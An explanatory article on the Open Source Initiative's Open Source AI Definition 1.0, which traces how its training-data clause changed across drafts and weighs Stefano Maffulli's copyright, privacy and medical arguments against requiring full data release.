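# Stefano Maffulli's case against requiring full training-data release in open-source AI

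## What is "data information", and what must a developer release?

The Open Source Initiative (OSI) is a non-profit, founded in 1998, that maintains the Open Source Definition, the criteria for calling software open source. On 28 October 2024 it published a companion text for artificial intelligence, version 1.0 of the Open Source AI Definition (OSAID), which lists what the maker of an AI system must release to call the system open source. Its most disputed clause concerns training data, the text, images or records from which a machine-learning system learns. The maker must release "data information", a description of the training data detailed enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system, but need not release the data itself.

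Stefano Maffulli ran the Open Source Initiative (OSI) while it wrote that clause, and he argued for it in public. The OSI named him its first executive director on 8 September 2021 (Open Source Initiative, 2021). He left in October 2025 to continue working on open-source AI and data governance (Open Source Initiative, *OSI charts next phase for the organization with executive director search*, 2025). Deborah Bryant, a former OSI policy director, filled in until Duane O'Brien took over on 13 April 2026 (Open Source Initiative, *Welcoming the New Executive Director!*, 2026).

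### The missing source code

Open-source software rests on four freedoms, which the OSI took from the Free Software Definition: anyone may use the program for any purpose, study how it works, modify it, and share it with or without changes. A working copy is enough to use or share a program, but studying or modifying it requires the source code, the text that programmers write and that a compiler turns into the file people run. The Open Source Definition also requires the source to be in the form in which a programmer would prefer to modify the program, so scrambled code does not comply.

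To train a model, developers collect data and run it through processing code, which filters the data and converts it to a uniform format (text becomes tokens, the short fragments that a language model reads). Training code then feeds the data to the model in batches. After each batch, the code adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to reduce its errors slightly. A large model has billions of weights, and no person wrote any of them. Someone who has the weights can run the model and adapt it by fine-tuning, which is further training on new data, but they cannot tell from the weights what data the model was trained on.

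According to the Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* (FAQ), nobody had a clear answer to which part of an AI system is its source code when work on the OSAID began. People who adapt a model often start with the weights, but the training code most resembles a program, and the weights were produced from the data. The OSI eventually kept the old idea of a preferred form for making modifications and applied it to a combination of components.

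The OSI does not count training data as source code. In its FAQ, the OSI contrasts training data with the source code of the Linux kernel, which programmers write, can read, and can use to reliably rebuild the same binary. A language model's behaviour comes from training, often in ways its makers cannot predict or explain, and even they struggle to repeat a training run. The OSI concludes that data matters for studying a model but is not necessarily what practitioners use when they modify one. The contrast with the kernel shows that data differs from source code, but not that people can modify a model without the data.

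### Three requirements

Version 1.0 is still the current text, although the Open Source Initiative began public discussions of its future, the *Open Source AI Salons* (2026), in November 2026. Version 1.0 sets three requirements, and a system must meet all of them.

The developer must release three things: the parameters, meaning the weights and other configuration settings; the complete source code used to train and run the system, including the data-filtering code, training settings, testing code and model architecture; and data information. All three are required even if a company describes its release as "open source weights" rather than as a system. This distinguishes the OSI's label from "open weights", the usual name for any model whose weights people can download, whatever its maker discloses about data and training code.

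Code must carry an OSI-approved licence, while data information and parameters need only "OSI-approved terms". The OSI deliberately chose the vaguer word because nobody yet knows whether copyright covers weights, and a copyright licence has no effect where there is no copyright. Two years later the matter is still unsettled. *How to Think About Open Weight Models* (2026), by the software-industry analyst firm RedMonk, reports that the Linux Foundation submitted OpenMDW-1.1, a licence designed for models, for OSI approval in mid-August 2026. By early September the discussion had passed 90 messages and approval looked uncertain.

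The OSI requires data information to be detailed enough that "a skilled person can build a substantially equivalent system". A skilled person is someone with the current knowledge, experience and competence for the job. At a minimum, the developer must include three things in the data information.

One requirement is a complete description of all the training data, including data that others cannot obtain. The developer must disclose where the data came from, its scope and characteristics, and how it was obtained, selected, labeled, processed and filtered. For data that outsiders cannot see, this description is all they have to rely on.

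The developer must also release a list of all publicly available training data and where to get each item. As the text is worded, a link is enough.

The developer must also list all the training data available from third parties and where to get it, "including for fee". An AI system can therefore be open source under the OSI's definition and still be expensive to rebuild.

None of this requires the developer to release any training data. The trade publication BigDATAwire (2024) reported the rule this way on the day it was released.

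### Open, public, obtainable and unshareable data

The FAQ sorts training data into four kinds, based on what the law lets a developer do with it, and sets a requirement for each.

- Open data is data that anyone may copy, preserve, modify and reshare. The developer must share it.
- Public data is data that others can inspect for as long as it remains available, such as pages on the web. The developer must disclose it with full details of where to find it, and must describe it too, in case it later disappears.
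- Obtainable data is data that others can get hold of, possibly by paying. The OSI compares it to a part that the builder of an open hardware design has to buy. The developer must disclose where to get it.
- Unshareable data is data that the developer cannot pass on "for explainable reasons", such as records that identify people. The developer must describe it closely enough for users to understand the biases it may have left in the system, and for a hospital, say, to assemble a dataset of identical structure from its own patients.

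The duty to share open data is stricter than the corresponding duty in the OSAID itself, which is to list the data and where to find it. Elsewhere in the FAQ, the OSI goes further and counts "all legally shareable data" as part of the preferred form. A January 2025 presentation by the OSPO Alliance (2025), a network of open-source programme offices, likewise describes the rule as requiring a complete list of the data plus "the actual dataset, when allowed". A developer who only links to an open dataset on somebody else's server therefore complies with the definition but arguably falls short of the FAQ. This difference will matter in practice if the server goes down. The definition should prevail, since it is the standard and the FAQ is commentary on it.

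The OSAID does not define "unshareable", so the only guide is the FAQ's phrase "explainable reasons". Because the OSI does not review individual AI systems, nobody is responsible for deciding whether an explanation is good enough.

### An invented case: the chest X-ray model

Suppose a company uses 200,000 chest X-rays to train a model that detects pneumonia, and it wants to call the model open source. It downloads 120,000 of the X-rays from open research collections and licenses 50,000 from an image vendor for a fee. The remaining 30,000 come from one hospital's records, under an agreement that forbids the company from sharing them.

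| Portion | What the company must publish | What may stay private |
|---|---|---|
| 120,000 open images | The name of each collection and where to download it; under the FAQ, the images too | Nothing under the FAQ; under the definition's text, the company's own copy |
| 50,000 licensed images | The vendor, the product and where to buy it | The images |
| 30,000 hospital images | Where the records came from and which years they cover; the mix of ages, sexes and diagnoses; how the company selected, labelled and cleaned them | The images, the doctors' reports and the patients' identities |

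The complete description must cover all 200,000 images, so the company also has to explain how it chose and labelled the open and licensed ones. It must release the weights and the code too, including the scripts that stripped names from the hospital's images and resized them, even though outsiders will never run those scripts on the originals. If the company started with 34,000 hospital X-rays and threw out 4,000 as too blurred, it has to publish the rule it used to exclude them.

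A second hospital could then download the 120,000 open images, pay the vendor for the 50,000, and add 30,000 of its own X-rays, prepared with the same scripts. A university with no patients or budget could train on the 120,000 alone. The OSI considers both routes in its FAQ. Neither would reproduce the company's model exactly, and the OSAID has no test for whether a rebuilt system is "substantially equivalent" to the original.

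It also sets no limit on how much of the data can be unshareable. If the proportions were reversed and 85% of the X-rays could not leave the hospital, the company would have to release the same kinds of documents and could use the same label.

### Which systems qualify?

In the first half of 2024, the OSI had volunteers test a draft of the definition on about a dozen AI systems. The volunteers mostly searched for legal documents, checking whether each required component had one that allowed people to use, study, modify and share it. The *Initial Report on Definition Validation* (2024), posted on the OSI's forum, covers eleven systems. For seven of them, nobody from the developer took part, and the volunteers often could not find the documents.

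The Open Source Initiative's *Explaining the concept of Data information*, from the middle of that year, gives the early verdicts. The language model families Pythia, from the research group EleutherAI, and OLMo, from the Allen Institute for AI, would pass. Falcon, Grok, Llama and Mistral would fail, even with a better licence, because their makers shared no data information. BLOOM and StarCoder would fail because their terms restrict what people may use the models for, which open-source terms may not do.

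The list had changed by the time of the FAQ. The models that passed now included Amber and CrystalCoder, both from the LLM360 project, and Google's T5. Falcon had joined BLOOM and StarCoder2 in a group that "would probably pass" with different legal terms, and the OSI gave no reason for the change. Llama 2, Grok, Microsoft's Phi-2 and Mistral's Mixtral still failed. According to the forum, Mixtral failed because its data-processing code had no approved licence.

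These verdicts are no longer current, and the OSI said that they were "not certifications of any kind". They were weak evidence even in 2024, because nobody tried to rebuild a system from its data information. When a forum member asked whether the check covered that, they were told that the checklist embodied a hypothesis about what a skilled person would need. Someone later conceded in the thread that reviewers who could not find the components could not properly test that hypothesis.

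Another forum post, *The Open Source AI Definition used in the wild*, from 2025, reports that every system that qualified had released its training datasets anyway. The post included a request for examples of systems whose makers publish the training code and the complete data-processing code but withhold the datasets, and the one reply named none. So none of the systems reviewed passed by relying on the allowance for unshareable data, which is what separates the OSAID from a rule of full release. The OSI's *Checklist to evaluate machine learning systems* may help explain why. A developer who releases the datasets should satisfy the data requirement outright, but for any other system a reviewer has to "extrapolate" from research papers, technical reports and data cards (short summaries of a dataset).

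Newer surveys use other criteria. On 29 May 2026 the digital ministers of the G7 countries approved a shared vocabulary for AI openness, which the Open Source Initiative (2026) had helped to prepare. RedMonk's *The G7 on Open Source vs Open Weights* (2026) describes its four tiers roughly as follows. "Weights Available AI" has restrictions on use. "Open Weights AI" has weights and running code under an OSI licence. "Open Source AI" adds the full training code but does not have to include the data, and "Open Source AI with Open Data" includes everything. RedMonk classified 40 models that were not closed, placing 20 in each of the two lower tiers and none in the upper two. It left out OLMo and Pythia, which come with data, code and weights, because it did not consider them competitive. The models that came closest to the upper tiers lacked the full training code. IBM had documented its training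 in detail without publishing the code, and DeepSeek had published only part of its own.

Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (September 2026 edition) reports that none of sixteen notable open releases came with the data recipe that the OSI asks for.

Fuller disclosure is easier to find among less capable models. In August 2026, the European Open Source AI Index, which ranks models by openness, had YuLan-Mini, the Swiss model Apertus, BLOOMZ, OLMo 3 and SmolLM3 at the top, with Pythia eighth. A high rank does not mean that a model meets the OSAID. BLOOMZ ranks third, but it derives from BLOOM, which the OSI's volunteers had failed because of its restrictions on use.

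The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis (2025) gave 89 points to OLMo and 67 to NVIDIA's Nemotron Nano 9B v2 on its openness index. The NVIDIA model may be the closest so far to the case the OSI wrote its rule for. Artificial Analysis uses it in its grading scheme as the example of a model whose maker has described all its pre-training sources, including the withheld ones, and has released more than a trillion tokens of the data.

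## How did the data requirement change between drafts?

*The drafts of the Open Source AI Definition* lists the ten drafts the OSI wrote before version 1.0. None of the drafts from version 0.0.6, early in 2024, to the second release candidate that October required developers to release their training data. Over those months, the OSI changed how fully developers had to describe the data, and it also changed its reasons for accepting a description instead of the data itself.

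At the first town hall on the definition, on 12 January 2024, a speaker wondered whether people need the full dataset or whether it is "sufficient to have a detailed description of what went into it". The quote comes from *The Missing Third Leg*, in which Sam Johnston published extracts from transcripts of eighteen of these meetings. Johnston worked with Kwaai, a volunteer open-source AI lab, and opposed the OSI's approach. The OSI's *Takeaways from the "Defining Open AI" community workshop* reports that some AI developers had already said at an early workshop that they could modify a model without the original dataset if they had a sufficiently precise description of it. A few other participants thought of the data as the source code and the model as the compiled program.

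| Draft | Date | Wording that changed | Status of the datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0.6 | Early 2024 | "Sufficiently detailed information on how the system was trained" | Optional |
| 0.0.7.1 | Spring 2024 | New name, "data transparency"; "including" becomes "may include" | Optional |
| 0.0.8 | April 2024 | New name, "data information"; new test, whether someone with the right skills can "recreate" an equivalent system "using the same or similar data" | Optional |
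| 0.0.9 | August 2024 | The announcement calls training data "a benefit, not a requirement" | Not required |
| RC1 | October 2024 | "Recreate" becomes "build"; "using the same or similar data" disappears; a description and two lists become compulsory | No duty to release |
| RC2 | October 2024 | "Detailed description" becomes "complete description" | No duty to release |
| 1.0 | 28 October 2024 | Same data clause as RC2 | No duty to release |

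### Sufficiently detailed for what?

In version 0.0.6, the Open Source Initiative asked for information about the datasets a developer had used, where they came from, and how the developer had selected, labelled and cleaned them. It listed the datasets themselves as optional components but forgot to list the information as required. In the forum thread *A new draft of the Open Source AI Definition*, Ben Cotton pointed out that "data" seemed to be both required and optional, and someone on the drafting side promised to add the missing line. Another participant wanted the text to distinguish a good description from a downloadable archive. Maffulli answered that there should be "no doubt" that the draft required only the description.

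A participant in a second thread, *The data requirement*, objected that "sufficiently detailed" meant nothing unless the OSI said what the detail was for, and suggested requiring enough detail to replicate the entire dataset. Maffulli replied that the clause was "really just a transparency requirement, using words from the EU AI Act", and that Open Future, a digital-policy think tank, had already criticised those words for not going far enough. He was willing to consider the stricter wording but asked how it would apply to federated learning, in which many machines each train on their own data and nobody assembles a single dataset.

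The Open Source Initiative corrected Cotton's inconsistency in version 0.0.7.1. It named the clause "data transparency" and added five kinds of information to the required list: training methods and the data's scope, provenance, labelling and cleaning. But it wrote in the clause that the information "may include" these things, so a developer could read them as required in the list and optional in the clause.

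In version 0.0.8, the Open Source Initiative first tied the data requirement to a purpose: the information had to be enough for someone to recreate a substantially equivalent system. It also renamed the requirement "data information", a change it attributed to feedback on the previous draft in its weekly update of 29 April. In a mid-2024 post for the Open Source Initiative, Maffulli compared the requirement to a recipe, in which the developer has to disclose all the ingredients, where they came from and how to prepare the dish.

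The words "or similar" gave developers some latitude. For example, Maffulli wrote that a model trained on posts licensed directly from Reddit could be open source if its developer disclosed enough for someone else to build an equivalent model with Reddit pages from Common Crawl, a free archive of the web.

### Two different reasons for leaving the data out

In the same post, Maffulli argued against requiring the datasets because sharing them was "full of traps". The traps he described were mostly legal. A developer may be allowed to distribute a dataset in one country but not in another, and a dataset that is available today may have to be taken down tomorrow. He also feared that the requirement would put open developers at a disadvantage to closed ones, who train on similar material and disclose nothing. He acknowledged that the OSI's analysis had shown that studying and modifying a machine-learning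 system "requires data", along with code and parameters, and that at first sight it therefore "makes sense" to demand the datasets under a permissive licence.

By August the OSI had changed its argument. In *Draft v.0.0.9 of the Open Source AI Definition*, it said that training data "is not part of the preferred form" for changing an existing system, because the model has already learned the correlations in the data. The OSI still considered data valuable for studying a system, especially for finding its biases, and it repeated that privacy and copyright law can prevent sharing. But it now treated its data requirements as going "beyond the preferred form".

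These two arguments support different rules. If people need the data but the law sometimes prevents its release, developers should have to release all the data they legally can. If people do not need the data to modify a model, developers have no such duty and may withhold even data that nobody else has rights over. A definition based on the second argument is hard to reconcile with the freedom to study, because the OSI itself says that data helps people study a system.

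Some readers of version 0.0.9 rejected the second argument. One proposed replacing the skilled-person test with a requirement for enough information, including the random values used in training, to recreate "an exact copy of the system using the same data". Another asked whether an exact copy was possible. A Japanese participant used the legal argument to support the OSI's wording, saying that many countries will probably allow training on copyrighted works but still forbid developers to pass the works on.

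### "If you can share the data you must"

The OSI moved back towards the legal argument within weeks. It wrote in *The Open Source AI Definition RC1 is available for comments*, which announced the first release candidate, that "all the training data needs to be shared and disclosed", in whatever form the law allows. It also admitted that, in its zeal to deal with data that owners have good reason to withhold, it had failed to make clear the basic requirement that "if you can share the ...". It said it had adjusted RC1 to reflect this and would look for a better way to express it in RC2.

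RC1 of *The Open Source AI Definition* contains no such duty, but the OSI did tighten the clause in another way. Earlier drafts, from version 0.0.7.1 on, had listed things the description "may" include or given examples of what it "would" include. In RC1, the information "must include" a detailed description of all the training data, a list of the public data and a list of the data that third parties can supply. This was probably the critics' largest gain in the drafting process, because a developer could no longer satisfy the clause with a general account of its methods.

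The OSI also removed "using the same or similar data", though the effect of that is harder to judge. The clause no longer specifies which data the skilled person should use. But someone who cannot get a hospital's records will have to train on other records either way, so the practical latitude is much the same. Even the OSI's own press release for version 1.0 included an endorsement that quoted the deleted words as if they were still in the clause.

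At the same time, the OSI dropped the original goal of the skilled-person test. In mid-2024 Maffulli had written that the data and code requirements were meant to let people "recreate that AI system from scratch". In the RC1 announcement, the OSI wrote that "reproducibility of AI science is not the objective". It wanted people to be able to fork a system, meaning to build a version that behaves differently, for instance with a bias removed or a security flaw fixed. In its FAQ, *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0*, the OSI likewise says that data information "doesn't mandate full reproducibility" but enables it. Yet the clause kept the test of building a "substantially equivalent system", which still reads like a test of rebuilding.

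The OSI added the word "complete" in RC2. According to the changelog in *The Open Source AI Definition v.1.0-RC2 is available for comments*, this was in response to comments from Manset, of the International Telecommunication Union, and Huang, of Samsung. RC1 already covered "all data used for training", so the change is fairly small, but it makes it harder to describe some sources thoroughly and others in a single line. The OSI also replaced "data cleaning" with "data processing and filtering", to match ordinary usage in the field.

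RC2 of *The Open Source AI Definition* still lacks the sentence that the OSI had promised to word better. Neither RC2 nor version 1.0 requires developers to release data they are free to share. The OSI put that requirement only in its commentary.

### What did the working groups vote for?

The OSI presented its choice to make datasets optional as based on evidence. Before version 0.0.6, it had asked working groups to examine particular AI systems and vote on which components people need in order to use, study, modify and share them. When it published that draft, it said that the division into required and optional components reflected the groups' results.

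A participant in the forum thread on *A new draft of the Open Source AI Definition* revisited the figures on the freedom to study. In the group for the language model BLOOM, 5 of 9 participants had concluded that people need access to the training dataset. In the Pythia group it was 4 of 5, and in the group for OpenCV, a computer-vision library, 4 of 9. Two of the four groups had a majority for access, and across the three with published figures, 13 of 23 participants favored it. These figures count anyone who did not vote as a no. The participant who compiled them doubted that voting was a good way to settle the matter, and claimed only that the figures showed a divided group, although the draft implied a consensus.

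Maffulli agreed that the debate was divisive. He thought the OSI's board would not be particularly interested in approving a purely aspirational definition "containing a null set of meaningful AI systems". He wanted to move to the next phase without requiring the dataset, and to record people's objections to transparency as "the next best thing".

Taken literally, the null-set argument was wrong. Pythia's and OLMo's developers had released their training data, and both models passed the OSI's review. The argument therefore depends on the word "meaningful", which Maffulli did not define. If he meant the models that most people use, then not requiring the data did not help much, because those models fail version 1.0 too. He later acknowledged this in *What is Open Source AI*, a January 2025 presentation, where he listed among the criticisms of the definition that "none of the top commercial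 releases" fit it. The argument is stronger when applied to future models from hospitals and others who might publish everything except their data.

In his mid-2024 post, Maffulli gave another account of the votes, writing that reviewers had ranked training datasets below training code and data transparency. This is compatible with the forum figures, because most members of a group can think a dataset is necessary for study while the groups together give more votes to training code. For the same reason, the ranking does not show that reviewers thought the dataset was unnecessary.

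Shortly before RC1, Johnston charged that a plain count of the votes would have made training data a requirement, and that the OSI avoided this only by giving some of those involved "vote nullifying superpowers". He also called the outcome "apparently pre-determined", because the OSI had suggested a description at the first town hall and had not moved "one millimeter" since. He blamed corporate capture, and named Cisco and Google among the sponsors.

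Johnston quotes Maffulli as answering at a town hall that the results were "never meant neither to be scientific, nor representative, nor democratic". That is a reasonable description of votes by a handful of volunteers, but the OSI had given those results as the basis for its list of optional components, and Maffulli had cited the ranking in defence of data information. If the votes represent nobody in particular, they cannot support either the list or his defence.

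Johnston's claim that the outcome was predetermined is partly supported. Maffulli's remark about the board suggests that a compulsory dataset had little chance from early 2024, however the groups voted. Johnston's other evidence is weaker. Johnston asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to search the transcripts specifically for predetermined positions and biases, which made it likely to report some. The speaker at the first town hall had presented the matter as an open question. Between January and October, the OSI also made the data description much more demanding, though it did not change its position on the datasets.

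The charge of corporate capture does not fit the text well. In RC1 the OSI required complete training and data-processing code, and noted in the announcement that corporations do not release it. Carlo Piana, who chaired the OSI's board, called the process "well-developed, thorough, inclusive and fair" when version 1.0 came out. He also said the staff had faithfully followed the board's directives, which somewhat supports the view that the board had set the limits.

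As a compromise, some participants wanted two grades of open-source AI. Karsten Wade had proposed "D+" for systems released with their training data and "D-" for those released without it. Shuji Sado, who translated the drafts into Japanese and was otherwise sympathetic to the OSI, came to think that something like this was necessary. He thought it unfair for a model built on fully released Japanese datasets to carry the same name as one whose maker had disclosed the minimum, but the OSI kept a single label.

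### Maffulli's summaries in 2025

After the release, Maffulli regularly described a stricter rule than the one the OSI published. His January 2025 slides list "the actual dataset, when allowed" among the things a developer must provide. His slides for a meeting of the OSI's affiliated organisations, *Open Source and AI* (2025), give the condition as "when legally possible". In a webinar later that year, *Data is the key to Open Source AI*, the requirement is "Full dataset (unless legally impossible)".

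Version 1.0 does not require that. The Kluwer Copyright Blog's *Open Source Artificial Intelligence Definition 1.0* (2025) reads the text the same way.

The difference matters for anyone who could share data but would prefer not to. For example, a newspaper might train a model on its own archive, which it fully owns and neither publishes nor sells access to. Under version 1.0, the newspaper can call the model open source if it describes the archive completely and releases the code and weights. Under Maffulli's 2025 summaries, the model does not qualify, because the newspaper could legally release its articles. The FAQ's phrase "explainable reasons" leaves the case open, because the OSI does not say whether a commercial reason is good enough.

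The stricter rule that Maffulli stated in 2025 is the one that the OSI announced with RC1 but left out of the text. The OSI's *Report from OSS EU 2025 and AI_dev* (2025), on two talks that Maffulli and a colleague gave in Amsterdam, is also inconsistent about the rule. It lists "the complete training data" as a requirement, with detailed information as a substitute when the data cannot be distributed. Further down, it presents data information as an alternative to requiring publication of the complete dataset, without that condition.

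In May 2026 something close to Maffulli's version did enter an official document, the G7 (2026) ministers' shared vocabulary for AI openness. The ministers allow exceptions to the release of full training data where sharing is "legally or technically impossible", and ask for data information instead. Their drafting is untidy, because they also write in the same entry that open-source AI includes "possibly full training data". They copied most of the OSI's data clause but left out its reference to a skilled person. Their separate top tier for systems released with all their data resembles Wade's proposal.

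The Open Source Initiative said that the G7 criteria broadly follow its own definition but "restrict exceptions to publishing training data" to cases where publication is impossible. Maffulli's summaries had obscured this difference from version 1.0. RedMonk saw less agreement, because the ministers wrote that the meaning of open-source AI "remains contested", which it took as an implicit rejection of the existing definitions.

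### Where the text stands

Maffulli called version 1.0 "a conversation starter" in his January 2025 slides and proposed a timetable for revising it. The OSI would set up a working group and collect problems during 2025, then work in 2026 to fix the major ones by the fourth quarter. He left the OSI before the 2026 work was due.

The conversation resumed on 21 October 2026 in Raleigh, North Carolina, where the Open Source Initiative (OSI) held its first Open Source AI Salon after the All Things Open conference. The OSI's *Open Source AI Salon* (2026) invited a small group of experts to examine the definition's impact and "shape its practical application", and asked them not to share the registration link. The OSI scheduled a second salon in Barcelona for 27 October. It wants participants to discuss the definition's future and identify where they agree and disagree. Under the Chatham House Rule,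 they may repeat what they hear but not who said it. This may make discussion franker than in the public town halls of 2024, but it will also make it harder for outsiders to check how the OSI arrives at any new wording.

On 1 December 2026, the Open Source Initiative's website still listed version 1.0 and no successor. Version 1.0 uses the data clause from RC2, which requires a complete description of the training data but does not include "if you can share the data you must".

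## Do copyright, privacy and medical confidentiality justify not requiring the data?

In his mid-2024 post for the Open Source Initiative, Maffulli based the legal case against compulsory release on three examples. The first was the Pile, the text collection that EleutherAI used to train Pythia. It went offline after a copyright complaint that was still before the US courts when he wrote. Sharing it appeared to be legal in Japan, but nobody was sure about the EU. The second was Dolma, the Allen Institute's dataset for OLMo, which he thought had the same legal problems, although nobody had sued the institute. The third was federated learning, which never produces a single dataset to release.

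Maffulli asked a question about each example. If a dataset is legal only in Japan, is the model open source only in Japan? If a developer has to withdraw a dataset, does the model stop being open source, and what happens to the applications built on it? If no dataset exists, can the model ever be open source? He offered data information as the answer to all three, because a skilled person could replace the illegal or missing material with something similar.

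Maffulli was right about the Pile and Dolma. Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025), in *The Common Pile v0.1*, confirm that the Pile was subject to takedown notices. They also explain that the Allen Institute's permissive licence for Dolma covers the collection but not the individual documents, whose authors keep their copyright. People who download Dolma therefore still lack permission from those who wrote the web pages in it.

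His questions are less of a problem for a release rule than they seem. The OSI could settle the matter of withdrawn datasets by judging a model on what its developer published at release. The Japan question is also a problem for the softer rule that Maffulli described in 2025, under which developers must release the full dataset unless that is legally impossible. It is unclear which country's law would determine what is impossible. Version 1.0 avoids this question only because it never requires developers to release the data.

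Federated learning also makes the OSAID hard to satisfy. The definition requires a complete description of the data, but if several hospitals train a model this way, the project's coordinator may never see the records. The hospitals could supply the descriptions. But if the definition can require descriptions from the hospitals, it could in principle require the data too, so the obstacle to requiring the data is patient confidentiality, not federated learning.

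### Permission to copy is not permission to publish

Felix Reda, a former member of the European Parliament who became director of developer policy at GitHub, strengthened the copyright argument in *Copyright law makes a case for requiring data information*. Open-source licensing assumes that whoever releases a program has the right to redistribute everything in it. Reda points out that AI developers often have no such right over their training data. The EU, Japan and Singapore have text and data mining exceptions, which let people copy protected works for computer analysis. The EU's exceptions cover copying but not putting the works online. A definition that required publishing the training data would therefore prevent open-source developers from relying on exceptions that legislators wrote partly to encourage AI, while proprietary developers could still use them.

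Reda gives the example of a model trained on public web text whose owners have reserved all rights but have not opted out of data mining. The developer may copy the text but may not republish it. If the developer discloses which version of each page it used, when and how it fetched the page, and how it tokenized the text, someone else can collect the same text and train an equivalent model without either of them breaking the law.

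This is a good argument for accepting a list of links instead of a copy of the web. It applies much less to data that only the developer can see, because the second person in the example has to be able to fetch the pages. Even for web text, the method gets less reliable over time. Kandpal and colleagues cite a sharp rise from mid-2023 in the number of websites that block AI crawlers. If a site's owner opts out after the original developer collects its text for training, the newcomer may have no legal way to get that text.

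US courts have so far made a similar distinction. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, in June 2025, Judge William Alsup held that training on books Anthropic had bought was fair use, but that building a permanent library of pirated copies was not. Anthropic later agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle. Two days after Alsup's ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta in *Kadrey v. Meta*, but he attributed the result to the plaintiffs' weak arguments and warned that training without permission would often be illegal. Neither judge held that a developer may publish the books it trained on.

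Using public domain works doesn't solve the problem either, according to Reda, because their status varies by country. Documents by US government employees are free of copyright in the US but not necessarily elsewhere. The earliest Mickey Mouse is in the public domain in the US, but an 1892 treaty keeps it under copyright in Germany. A developer who copies a work has to follow the law of the country where the copying happens, but one who posts it online has to follow the law wherever people can download it.

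### Does the rule protect candid developers?

Maffulli also argued that a release rule would penalize developers for disclosing their data. He suspected that OpenAI, Anthropic and other closed developers had trained on the same questionable material found in the Pile and Dolma, but this would be expensive for outsiders to prove. An open developer that publishes its dataset gives potential plaintiffs the proof for free. In *For the good of us all*, an essay for All Things Open, he added that small developers, unlike large corporations, cannot afford to deal with such legal trouble.

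The OSAID's data information requirement removes only part of the incentive. A developer who does not distribute the works cannot be sued for distributing them, but must still list public sources and explain how everything else was obtained. That is most of what a rights holder needs to complain about the training. The source of the books mattered a great deal in the Anthropic case, and the OSAID would also require a developer who had used a pirate library to disclose it.

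EU law has since slightly narrowed the gap between open and closed developers. The AI Act requires makers of general-purpose models, including open-source ones, to publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission's July 2025 template for the summary asks developers to name the large public datasets they used and the top 10% of the web domains they scraped, by amount of content. Smaller companies may list fewer. This is far less than the OSAID requires, but closed developers now have to disclose more than Maffulli assumed.

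### How small is the niche?

The Open Source Initiative warns in its FAQ that requiring the full release of training data would limit open-source AI to models trainable on open data, a niche it expects to be "tiny". Its *How we passed the AI conundrums* explains that freely shareable data is a tiny fraction of what powerful systems need.

Kandpal and colleagues tested something close to this claim. They collected about 8 terabytes of public-domain and openly licensed text from 30 sources, including research papers, government documents, old books, code and transcripts of more than a million YouTube videos. An earlier collection with similar rules, the Open License Corpus, had 0.85 terabytes. They then trained two 7-billion-parameter models, called Comma, one on 1 trillion tokens and the other on 2 trillion. Both performed about as well as models of the same size, such as Meta's Llama 1 and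 Llama 2, that were trained on unlicensed text with similar amounts of computing power.

So people can build a useful language model from data they are free to pass on, at least in English. But the Llama models in that comparison date from 2023, and the best models of late 2026 are much better. The Comma results also do not show how well a much larger model would perform if it were trained on openly licensed text. Much less of this text is available in other languages. *The German Commons* (Gienapp, 2025) describes the largest collection of openly licensed German text at the time, which has 154.56 billion tokens, about 15% of the number used in the smaller Comma run.

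The Common Pile also shows how much work a clean dataset takes. People often repost protected works under licences they had no right to grant, so the team excluded several popular sources and checked the 1,000 largest web domains by hand. They admit that some wrongly licensed text probably remains. They also included US government documents and books published before 1929, which are the kinds of work that Reda says may be protected in other countries, so even this dataset may not be legal to share everywhere.

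A report by the Open Source Initiative on two conference talks in 2025 also argues that large datasets inevitably contain some protected works, and that a model should not lose its open-source status when one is found. That seems reasonable, but a release rule could let the developer remove the work.

Developers of some larger models have also made their training data public, but they accepted more legal uncertainty. Switzerland's Apertus, from 2025, has up to 70 billion parameters and was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, and the largest Olmo 3 has 32 billion parameters. Both rely heavily on web text that its authors have not openly licensed. The OSI's report describes OLMo as trained "entirely on open datasets", which is true of the collections but not of every document in them. These projects show that developers can disclose their data at this scale, but not that doing so is legally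 safe in every country.

The niche argument therefore holds for the strongest general models and for many languages, and fails for small English models. But every system that passed the OSI's review had released its datasets anyway, so the OSI has yet to show that its exception makes the niche any larger.

### Patients who agree to training but not to publication

Maffulli's most persuasive example is medical data. A patient may be happy for a hospital to train a diagnostic model on their scan but not want the scan published online. If open-source status required publishing the scans, no model trained on them could qualify, even if its maker released everything else. Maffulli wrote that a release rule would mean "totally excluding" open-source AI built on private data. Proprietary developers could still train on patient records, since the rule would not apply to them. The FAQ extends the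 argument to Indigenous knowledge, which communities often protect by rules that do not fit ordinary licences.

In *How we passed the AI conundrums*, the Open Source Initiative gives the example of a model that recognises bone cancer on X-rays. The Initiative asks the model's developer to release "an anonymized sample" of the data along with the code and the description. Version 1.0 does not require the sample, though it would help a second hospital check that its own records were in the right form.

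The OSI compares the missing X-rays to the proprietary system libraries on which some open-source programs depend. Emacs, a text editor, is still open source when it runs on a Mac, and the GNU General Public License lets developers leave out components that normally come with the operating system. The comparison is weak at one important point, because a Mac owner already has a working copy of Apple's libraries, but a person who downloads the bone-cancer model does not have the X-rays. A large hospital can substitute its own X-rays, but a patients' group or a small clinic cannot.

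The bone-cancer model is also hypothetical. None of the five systems the FAQ lists as passing is medical, and in September 2025 the OSI was still asking developers in medicine and biotechnology to send it use cases. The OSI has argued for the exception on behalf of hospitals but has not named a healthcare model that withholds patient data and meets the definition.

The weights of a model trained on personal data might themselves raise privacy problems, because models can memorise parts of their training data. In Opinion 28/2024, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, rejected the idea that such a model is always anonymous. To treat a model as anonymous, a developer must show that people are very unlikely to be able to extract personal data from it, directly or through queries, by any means they could reasonably be expected to use.

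That is harder to show for public weights than for a service inside one hospital. Anyone can attack a downloaded model in private for as long as they like, and the hospital cannot recall the copies. A classifier that returns only the probability of pneumonia probably reveals little, but a language model trained on doctors' letters might repeat parts of them. If the weights can reveal patients' data, the hospital should not publish them, and because the OSAID makes no privacy exception for weights, the model cannot be open source under either rule. The medical exception therefore helps only where the records are too sensitive to publish but the weights are not. There are probably many such models, but fewer than the OSI implies.

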